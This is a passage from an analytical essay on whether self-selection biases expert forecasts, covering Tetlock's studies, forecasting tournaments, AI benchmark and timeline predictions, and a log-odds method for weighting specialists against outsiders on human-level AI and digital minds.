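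Tetlock asked experts about subjects inside and outside their fields, so an expert on Russia could answer some questions as a specialist and others as a well-informed outsider. This comparison is better than most because a person's general optimism should affect both kinds of answer.

Specialists were hardly more accurate than the outsiders, if at all. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) write in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. They think knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively. But some knowledge did help, since Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people with little knowledge of the subject, did much worse than the experts (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political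 Judgment*).

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, forecasters in general overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than outsiders. Self-selection would produce this error if people tend to study the countries they expect to change most. Publicity is another possible cause, since Tetlock found that overconfident forecasters were more prominent in the media. Whatever the cause, moving the specialists' forecasts towards the outsiders' would probably have made them slightly more accurate.

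Many of the experts also changed their minds too little after a wrong forecast. Tetlock calculated how much each person should have updated, using Bayes' rule and the probabilities they had given beforehand. Experts who relied on one big theory made only 19% of that change, while those who drew on many ideas made 59%. An initial view that came from self-selection could therefore last a long time, even in a field where events regularly prove people wrong.

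Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Tetlock's study was too hard on experts. Tetlock chose difficult questions and left out absurd answers, such as an economy growing by a million per cent, so random guesses scored better than they otherwise would have. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing, but it is a weaker defence of specialists against informed outsiders, who would also have got the easy questions right.

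### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, punishes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance gets one of two scores:

- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The event doesn't happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. One score means little, so researchers average over many questions.

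The Brier score measures the size of errors and ignores their direction. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 70% chance gets the same average score, 0.29, as one who gave each a 30% chance, although the first overestimated how often the events would happen and the second underestimated it. A check for self-selection therefore also has to compare the average forecast with how often the events happened.

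Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compared specialists with other forecasters in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear weapons averaged a Brier score of 0.034, and other forecasters averaged 0.057 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, since a dangerous world makes their work seem more important. Both groups overestimated the danger, but the specialists did so less. Moving the specialists' forecasts towards the generalists' would have made them less accurate.

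On a second subject, changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. There was also no sign that specialists overestimated the probability of border changes, because both groups underestimated it.

The specialists' advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons grew with time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how well each group separated the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 25-year forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. This is encouraging for anyone relying on experts' long-range forecasts, but the samples were tiny. Only four forecasters in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed nuclear status.

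### Early predictions about AI

AI's founders were too optimistic about its progress, as we would expect from self-selection. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Outsiders such as Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI to alchemy that same year, had a better sense of how far away such machines were.

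Famous failures are a biased sample, though, because people enjoy repeating them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and both looked like older predictions that had already failed. Both groups made the same mistake, so moving the experts' forecasts towards those of the non-experts would not have improved them.

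Whether forecasters chose to publish mattered more than whether they were experts. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which Armstrong posted on Sotala's behalf, compares published predictions with a 1973 poll of 63 people working in or around AI. One expected human-level AI within ten years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. These answers were generally later than the predictions that experts had volunteered in public. A reader in 1973 would have been right to adjust the published predictions towards the poll's later dates.

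The poll's median answer was 50 years, or 2023, which was too early because no machine could do everything an adult can by then. The 26 people who chose more than 50 years, the largest group, have not been wrong so far. Even in AI's optimistic early decades, a good part of the field was cautious when polled.

### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about particular tasks as well as human-level AI. In the first survey, in 2016, the median researcher thought it would take about 34 years, until around 2050, for AI to have an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so the forecast was probably more than twenty years too late.

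In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about 2022, less than six years later. No robot could do it by then. The researchers were too optimistic about this task, which most teenagers can do, but far too pessimistic about one that most mathematicians can't. Moving all their dates later would have improved the laundry forecast but made the other one worse.

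In 2023, the researchers gave at least an even chance that AI would reach several other milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and retraining a language model without help. Coding agents in 2026 do both routinely, so these forecasts were also too late, though by only a couple of years. No outsiders answered the same questions in these surveys, so the results show the direction of the researchers' errors but not whether anyone else would have done better.

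### The persuasion tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from both specialists and outsiders in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

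| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four. If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored much better than both. Moving the experts' forecasts halfway towards the superforecasters' would have worsened their score to 0.69.

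The superforecasters' mistake on MATH came partly from missing the news that Google's Minerva model had raised the best score from 7% to 50% in July 2022. Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024. The AI experts had apparently heard about Minerva in time, or at least had better instincts about what such models could do. This looks like a simple learning effect, in which people who follow a field know its latest results.

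On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, the experts were further off than the superforecasters, in the direction expected from self-selection. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. Moving the experts' forecasts towards the superforecasters' would have made them more accurate.

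Together, these results weaken the case for trusting the AI experts' judgement. In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were closer for AI, which progressed faster than either group expected, but further off for green technology, which progressed more slowly than either expected. The AI experts might simply be optimistic about their own field and have been lucky that it progressed quickly. Their early knowledge of Minerva counts against this explanation, but it bears directly on only one of the four questions.

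Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but individuals in both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one group over the other would have.

### Other outsiders

Superforecasters are only one kind of outsider, and others have done better on AI. In 2021 Steinhardt, an AI researcher, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores for the next four years. They predicted that the best score on MATH after one year would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Steinhardt then began publishing his own forecasts, and after the second year he ranked them about level with those of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. He ranked the tournament's AI experts next, then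 its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last.

Steinhardt could not yet score the tournament's forecasts against results, so he compared them with newer forecasts on Metaculus, which is partly why Metaculus does so well in his comparison. But the later results support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters. The Metaculus crowd is also self-selected, since people choose which questions to answer, and those who answer questions about AI benchmarks presumably follow AI. Adjusting the specialists' forecasts towards that crowd's would not have made them less accurate, but adjusting them towards the Hypermind forecasters' would have.

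*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* interprets Steinhardt's results as a sign that machine-learning researchers improved between the first year and the second while superforecasters didn't. That is doubtful, because his first-year impression of the researchers came from hallway chats and his second-year impression came from formal forecasts. Steinhardt suggests that the researchers who made formal forecasts took more care, and that experts willing to put a forecast on record may be better than those who aren't. If so, self-selection can also make specialists look more accurate than they are as a group.

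### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

People who already expect human-level AI very soon are the forecasters most likely to be biased towards early dates. At the start of 2025, a survey by the AI Digest website attracted 421 of them, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

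| Measure | Starting point | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
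| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts underestimated five of the seven measures, though two of those forecasts were almost exactly right, and overestimated only software repairs and public concern. Cutting each predicted change by a quarter to correct for optimism would have improved the two overestimates and worsened the other five forecasts. For example, the FrontierMath forecast would have fallen from 40% to 36%, further from the outcome, while the software repairs forecast would have fallen from 88% to about 84%, which is closer.

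Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from a starting figure that was several months old. But Epoch AI calculates that even with an up-to-date figure, typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion at most.

Among the survey's respondents, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. Adjusting the first group's forecasts towards the second's would therefore have made almost no difference to accuracy.

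The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, and most of the error comes from the 30% forecast. These forecasts don't show the overestimation that might be expected from people who worry about AI.

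Progress in 2026 surprised specialists again. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. A month after making predictions on 14 January, a METR specialist found her software forecasts "much too conservative", as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasters already had some of the earliest dates in the field.

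By November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Mathematics moved just as fast. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 an OpenAI model scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

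Most of the forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are too recent to score, but METR's figures are relevant to one of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. For several earlier models, the tasks they completed 80% of the time were roughly a fifth to a fifteenth as long as those they completed half the time. A model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time might therefore complete tasks of two to five hours 80% of the time. If time horizons keep doubling as they have, models would reach eight hours at the 80% level in 2027.

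In that case all three groups' forecasts would be too late, the superforecasters' by the least and the public's by about ten years. Moving the experts' forecast towards the superforecasters' would have improved it by making it earlier, whereas a correction for optimism would make it later. The panel's economists and policy specialists may again explain why the experts' date was later.

### When specialists expected too much

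The clearest case of AI specialists expecting too much comes from another METR project. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

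Becker and colleagues also asked people outside the study for forecasts. Machine-learning experts predicted a time saving of 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The tools actually slowed the work down. The AI specialists were far too optimistic, as self-selection would predict, but the economists were wrong by almost the same amount. Adjusting one group's forecast towards the other's would have made almost no difference, while a forecast that the tools had no effect would have been much closer than either.

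The result did not hold for long. *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) describes a second trial, which METR began later in 2025. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Self-selection also biased the estimates, because some programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they thought it would help most. The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

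The specialists' 38% may have been a reasonable forecast for a later year. Forecasters often get the timing of technology wrong, but the mistake matters to anyone who had to act on the forecast in 2025.

Some specialists also lowered their expectations during 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), one specialist cut the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% at the beginning of the year to about 15%. The following year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that several new models in a row had performed better than its author expected. The forecast dates have not arrived, so neither change can be counted as an error, but the changes suggest that specialists sometimes find reasons to move their dates later as well as earlier.

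### How much the record can settle

The recent AI results agree partly because they share a cause. Models that reason at length before answering raised scores on contest mathematics, FrontierMath and programming at about the same time. A group that failed to foresee this development would have lost on every question it affected. The tournament's four AI questions may therefore provide little more evidence than one or two independent questions would, and the experts' win on all four is less impressive than it looks.

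When forecasts are about milestones, we also tend to learn which were too late before we learn which were too early. Suppose that in 2022 a researcher named 2030 as the likely date for each of ten achievements. By late 2026, three have happened, so those three forecasts were too late. If the other seven don't happen until 2045, her forecasts were mostly too early, but nobody can know that yet. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as scores at the end of 2025, avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that specialists have underestimated AI.

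Another weakness of yes-or-no milestones is that when the answer is yes, whoever gave the highest probability gets the best score, even if they would have given a high probability to any AI milestone. For example, in August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the question).

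Superforecasters' weak results on AI are not a fair test of their general ability either. They earned their reputation on questions about world politics that resolved quickly, and the organisers chose events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*. On more than 400 such questions, their Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of competing groups. By 2022 nobody had tested whether the same skills work for rare and extreme events, and Tetlock and colleagues expected the advantage to shrink as events became rarer. AI's progress on benchmarks was faster than the steady trends such forecasters usually rely on, though it was not rare in that sense.

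Benchmarks are also only an indirect measure of progress toward transformative AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are some evidence against his view, but $30.4 billion is only about 0.03% of the world's yearly output. An economist who thinks AI will take decades to change the economy could accept every score in this record without changing her forecast. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues for multi-decade timelines, and he disagrees with people who expect AGI soon largely about what benchmark scores mean rather than how fast they will rise.

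In the persuasion tournament, participants who did well on the questions that resolved within a few years gave much the same estimates of existential risk as those who did badly. We therefore still cannot use short-term scores to identify the better long-term forecasters, and no such scores exist for AI consciousness.

The tournament's next results are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, a difference too small to matter. If he has, both groups will have been badly wrong, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.

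## Ways to weigh specialists against outsiders

Track records can't settle questions about 2050 or about consciousness, so a reader needs another way to weigh specialists against outsiders. If she can estimate how much of the gap between them comes from self-selection, she can take that part out:

corrected = specialists − s × (specialists − outsiders)

All the estimates are in log-odds, and s is the share of the gap due to selection. If s is 0, the whole gap comes from what the specialists learned, and their estimate needs no correction. If s is 1, the whole gap existed before they studied anything, and the corrected estimate is the same as the outsiders'. Rearranging the formula gives (1 − s) × specialists + s × outsiders, so s is also the weight given to the outsiders. Someone who gives the two groups equal weight is therefore implicitly assuming that selection explains half the gap.

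In the invented example of how self-selection shifts an average, the specialists ended at 65% and the outsiders at 26%, a gap of 1.69 in log-odds. Of that gap, 0.59 existed before the specialists saw any evidence, so s is 0.59 / 1.69, or 0.35. The formula then gives 51%, which is what the outsiders would have believed if they had seen the same evidence.

The digital minds researchers in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median 50.5% chance of a digital mind by 2040 (0.02 in log-odds), and the professional forecasters gave a median of 15% (−1.73).

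| s | Corrected log-odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.42 | 40% |
| 0.5 | −0.86 | 30% |
| 0.75 | −1.30 | 21% |

The outsiders' figure of 15% comes from only seven people. Even if they were a random sample of all professional forecasters, there would be only a 55% chance that the profession's true median lay between the third and fifth highest of their answers. With s at 0.5, an outsider figure of 5% would give a corrected estimate of 19%, and 25% would give 37%. An error of ten points in the outsiders' figure therefore changes the corrected estimate about as much as an error of 0.25 in s.

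Working in log-odds instead of percentages matters most for small probabilities. The persuasion tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The midpoint of the two forecasts is 1.1% when calculated in log-odds and 1.7% when calculated in percentages.

The value of s need not lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the people who go into digital minds research start at 70% and their studies bring them down to 50.5%, while outsiders stay at 15%. The initial gap was then larger than the present one, so s is about 1.5 and the corrected estimate is 7%, lower than either group's. This estimate is right in this case because outsiders who studied the same evidence would also lower their estimates. AI Impacts implicitly assumes that s is at most 1 when it treats the gap between groups as the upper limit on the bias.

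AI Impacts mentions wishful thinking and the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long things will take) as possible reasons, besides selection, for researchers' early dates. A reader who wants to correct for these too can do so by choosing a higher s.

### The mix of experts

Averaging forecasts across several kinds of expert involves choosing how much weight to give each group. Caviola and Saad's four expert groups had medians of 50.5% (18 digital minds researchers), 50% (18 AI experts), 35% (20 philosophers and other academics) and 15% (7 forecasters). Averaging these medians in log-odds gives 41% if the groups are weighted by size and 36% if they are weighted equally. If the recruiters had found 18 forecasters and only 7 digital minds researchers, with the same medians, the size-weighted average would have been 33%.

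The headcounts reflect who the recruiters knew and who agreed to take part, so there is no particular reason to weight the groups by them. Giving each group equal weight is also arbitrary, because the result depends on how someone draws the groups. For example, splitting the academics into philosophers and social scientists would double their combined weight relative to each other group.

### Reweighting and Heckman's model

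Reweighting by known traits, as Bourget and Chalmers did with philosophers, needs reliable figures for those traits in the whole population. Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that reweighting can make an estimate worse if the people who answered think differently from others in their group. Suppose a field is half academics and half company researchers, and 40% of each group expect human-level AI by 2040. Eighty academics answer a survey, and 40% of them expect it. Only 20 company researchers answer, and 80% of them expect it. The raw result is 48%. Weighting the two groups equally, to match the field, raises it to 60%, further from the true 40%.

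The choice of traits to reweight by can also introduce errors. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey had links to communities that take digital minds seriously. If some of them joined because good arguments persuaded them, giving the group less weight would remove part of what they learned along with the selection effect.

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) proposed a way to estimate selection. He applied it to women's work, where surveys record wages only for women who have jobs. The first stage of his method estimates how likely each kind of person is to enter the group. The second uses that likelihood to work out how strongly selected the entrants must be, and measures how their answers vary with the strength of that selection.

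Applying the method to AI would require something that affects who enters the field but has no other effect on what they believe. Suppose a compulsory programming course at some universities raises the share of students who go into AI from 5% to 20%. In the bell-curve model used earlier, entrants from universities with the course average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean in how much the field appeals to them, and entrants from the other universities average 2.06. If the first group gives human-level AI a 63% chance by some date and the second gives it 67%, their log-odds differ by 0.2, or about 0.3 per standard deviation of extra selection. Subtracting 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 from the first group's log-odds of 0.52 leaves 0.10, or a 52% chance. This estimates the forecast researchers would give if everyone had gone into AI.

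This method is attractive because it doesn't need the outsiders' opinions, but it is very sensitive to small errors. If the second group had said 69% instead of 67%, the corrected estimate would be 47%, and if they had said 65%, it would be 58%. The method also fails if the compulsory course changes students' views of AI, which a programming course might well do. Without a good variable like the course requirement, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that beliefs follow a bell curve.

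### Manski's bounds

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, begins from the principle that drawing conclusions about a population requires assumptions as well as data. His bounds show how little we can conclude without assumptions. If a share r of people respond and a share m of those say yes, then the share of everyone who would say yes is between m × r, if all the nonrespondents would say no, and m × r + (1 − r), if they would all say yes.

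Dominitz and Manski apply this to a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024, in which about 1.4% of the voters called took part. Of the respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about nonrespondents, the estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents supported Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If their support for him was zero to ten points lower than respondents' support, the estimate is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

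The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%, and 38% of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, the share of all researchers contacted who hold that view could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. If the share among nonrespondents is between 20% and 50%, the overall share is between 23% and 48%. When fewer than half respond, the overall median could be anywhere in the range of possible answers unless we make assumptions about the nonrespondents.

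For entry selection, the missing answers are the ones that people outside the field would have given if they had joined it. Nearly all of these answers are missing, so bounds that assume nothing are too wide to be useful. The bounds are much narrower if we assume that neither selection nor what the specialists learned lowered their estimate. The corrected figure for digital minds by 2040 must then lie between the forecasters' 15% and the specialists' 50.5%, which is the same as letting s take any value from 0 to 1. Narrowing the range further requires more evidence about s.

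### Weights based on performance

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions, regardless of how they came to their views. The organisers already know the answers or soon will. For each question, experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer. Experts get a high weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about nine times in ten, and little or no weight if their ranges contain it only half the time.

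Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions works best when those questions require the same skills as the real one. For example, engineers who estimate the life of a new valve can be tested on old valves. In the persuasion tournament, the weights would have favoured the experts if based on the AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters if based on the climate questions. It isn't obvious which set better resembles a question about the economy in 2050.

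There are no suitable test questions for consciousness. The nearest substitute is how well Caviola and Saad's participants guessed one another's answers. Those who guessed better tended to expect the total welfare capacity of digital minds to grow faster once the first one existed, but this could easily be due to chance.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, needs no test questions. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it even if most people voted yes.

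Caviola and Saad asked respondents to predict a median rather than votes, but one can try the same reasoning on their results. The AI experts' median for 2040 was 50%, and they had predicted a median of 32%. High estimates were surprisingly popular, which would suggest that the truth is higher still. The forecasters' median was 15%, and they had predicted 30%, which would suggest that the truth is lower.

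A deeper problem is that the method assumes the people who answer are a fair sample of the people whose answers they predict, and self-selection makes that doubtful. If self-selection made the 50% too high for AI experts in general, the same two numbers would imply a lower estimate instead of a higher one. The method also needs some participants to know the answer, and nobody can show that anyone does.

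### A procedure

None of these methods settles the matter alone, but a reader can combine what they offer in five steps.

1. Define the question and the target population. For self-selection, a sensible target is the people the specialists would be if chance had assigned them to the field. The outsiders should then be people with ordinary starting points, which rules out organised sceptics.
2. Correct each group's figure for response bias if possible, and compare groups that reached the subject by different routes. Someone whose employer told her to study AI is more informative about selection than someone who changed careers to do it.
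3. Estimate a range for s, from the views of newcomers or from studies that follow people over time.
4. Where questions have resolved, check whether moving the specialists towards the outsiders would have made the forecasts more accurate.
5. Calculate the corrected figure for both ends of the range and for more than one group of outsiders, and report the lowest and highest results.

Surveys that ask several professions the same questions are the most useful for the second step. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers focused on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Most academic economists chose their profession for reasons unrelated to AI, whereas many employees of AI companies presumably chose theirs for reasons related to it.

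The third step, estimating s, is the hardest. If newcomers to a field have not yet learned much, s is roughly the gap between newcomers and outsiders divided by the gap between specialists and outsiders. In the philosophy of religion, 77% of graduate students were theists, compared with 78% of specialists and 17% of other philosophers, which gives an s of 0.97. The low end of the students' margin of error gives about 0.76. Economics students' behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma gives about 0.7, because most of the final gap already existed in the first two years. All these figures are too high if the newcomers had already learned something relevant, as second-year economics students surely had.

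A study that followed people from before they chose a career would do better. In an invented example, the future AI specialists' odds were twice the others' at the start and 3.5 times the others' ten years later. The share of the later gap due to selection is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 3.5, or 0.55.

No one has published figures of this kind for AI, so the range has to come from weaker evidence, which can sometimes include what specialists report about themselves. One of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that a background in computer science and neuroscience had made them more confident about digital minds, which sounds like an effect of learning. Another expected to share the views of other effective altruists on digital minds and to differ greatly from the median person in a wealthy country, which could reflect selection or the influence of friends.

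### Human-level AI by 2050

For human-level AI, a range for s of 0 to 0.5 seems reasonable, and the upper end may be too high. AI researchers' forecast date moved 13 years in little more than a year, so their views evidently respond to new evidence. Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts on AI's impact within nine months, which suggests that at least half of the gap came from things the experts had noticed sooner. On the persuasion tournament's four AI questions, moving the experts' forecasts any distance towards the outsiders' would have made them worse. The leaders of AI companies were the only group Todd found to be mostly too optimistic about recent progress, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

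In the most recent large survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, the median expert's answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI will come before 2100, but the superforecasters' median date was three years earlier. If the superforecasters' answers are spread out like the experts', they imply about a 44% chance by 2050. Correcting the experts' figure with an s of 0.5 raises it from 40% to 42%.

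Many of those experts are economists or policy specialists, so a reader may prefer to start from AI researchers. In their 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, which suggests perhaps 52% by 2050. If the superforecasters are again the outsiders, the corrected figure is 50% when s is 0.25 and 48% when s is 0.5. This comparison is rougher because the surveys are more than two years apart and use different definitions of human-level AI.

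The two starting points together give a range of 40% to 52%. Self-selection accounts for only a few points of that range and matters much less than how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question was about machines that can do every task and 2116 when it was about the automation of every occupation.

The choice of outsiders can matter more than the choice of s. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave it only about 20% by 2039. If the Metaculus forecasters are the outsiders, correcting for self-selection would raise that 20% to at least 26% with an s of 0.25, and to at least 33% with an s of 0.5. I would not use these figures, because 80,000 Hours itself criticises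 the Metaculus question's definition of AGI, and the Metaculus crowd is self-selected too. But they show that a reader can't assume specialists expect AGI sooner than outsiders do.

Opinion may also have changed since the spring. The experts in Croxton's November article gave much earlier dates than the survey's median, but there were only a few of them, so checking for a shift would require asking the whole panel again.

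### Digital minds by 2040

For AI consciousness, s is probably higher, because specialists get no decisive feedback and the question itself draws people into the field, much as the question of God's existence does in philosophy of religion. But few people grow up with a firm belief about conscious machines, while many grow up with a religion, so selection is probably weaker than the 0.97 found for philosophers of religion. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 allows for how little is known.

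Groups other than the forecasters could serve as the outsiders. The AI researchers' answers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey imply about 30% for 2040, and the philosophers and other academics in Caviola and Saad's survey gave 35%. The table starts from the digital minds researchers' 50.5% in every case.

| Outsiders | Their figure | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters (7 people) | 15% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
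| AI researchers (582 people) | about 30% | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Philosophers and other academics (20 people) | 35% | 47% | 43% | 39% |

The results range from 21% to 47%, or from 35% to 47% without the seven forecasters, so the lowest estimates depend on very few people. The AI researchers are the best sample of the three, but they answered a looser question than Caviola and Saad's participants. They would probably have given a lower figure on the stricter question, which would also lower the corrected estimates in their row.

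Comparing the specialists with the philosophers and other academics probably corrects for only part of the specialists' self-selection, because both groups agreed to take the same long survey about digital minds.

The fourth step adds nothing here because no forecast about consciousness has resolved. However, the specialists' estimate depends partly on when they expect human-level AI. A reader who thinks those dates are wrong can correct them separately, then choose an s that covers only the specialists' views about consciousness, to avoid making the same correction twice.

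### Objections

For AI, any value of s is a guess. Quoting the specialists' median without comment assumes that s is 0, and dismissing them as enthusiasts assumes that it is 1. Trying a range of values shows whether the guess matters. Suppose a company would start studying its models' welfare if the chance of a digital mind by 2040 were above 10%. Every figure in the table is higher than that, so the company can act without knowing s. If its threshold were 35%, the decision would depend on s, and it would be worth paying for research to narrow the range.

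A worse danger is that people will use the formula to ignore experts they dislike. Anyone can say that climate scientists chose their field because they were already worried about the climate, set s at 0.9, and go on believing what they did before. The formula gives some protection when specialists are nearly certain. If climate scientists put the chance that people are warming the planet at 99% and the public puts it at 60%, even an s of 0.5 leaves a corrected figure of 92%. But an s of 0.9 would lower it to 70%, so the main protection has to come from the evidence for the chosen value of s.

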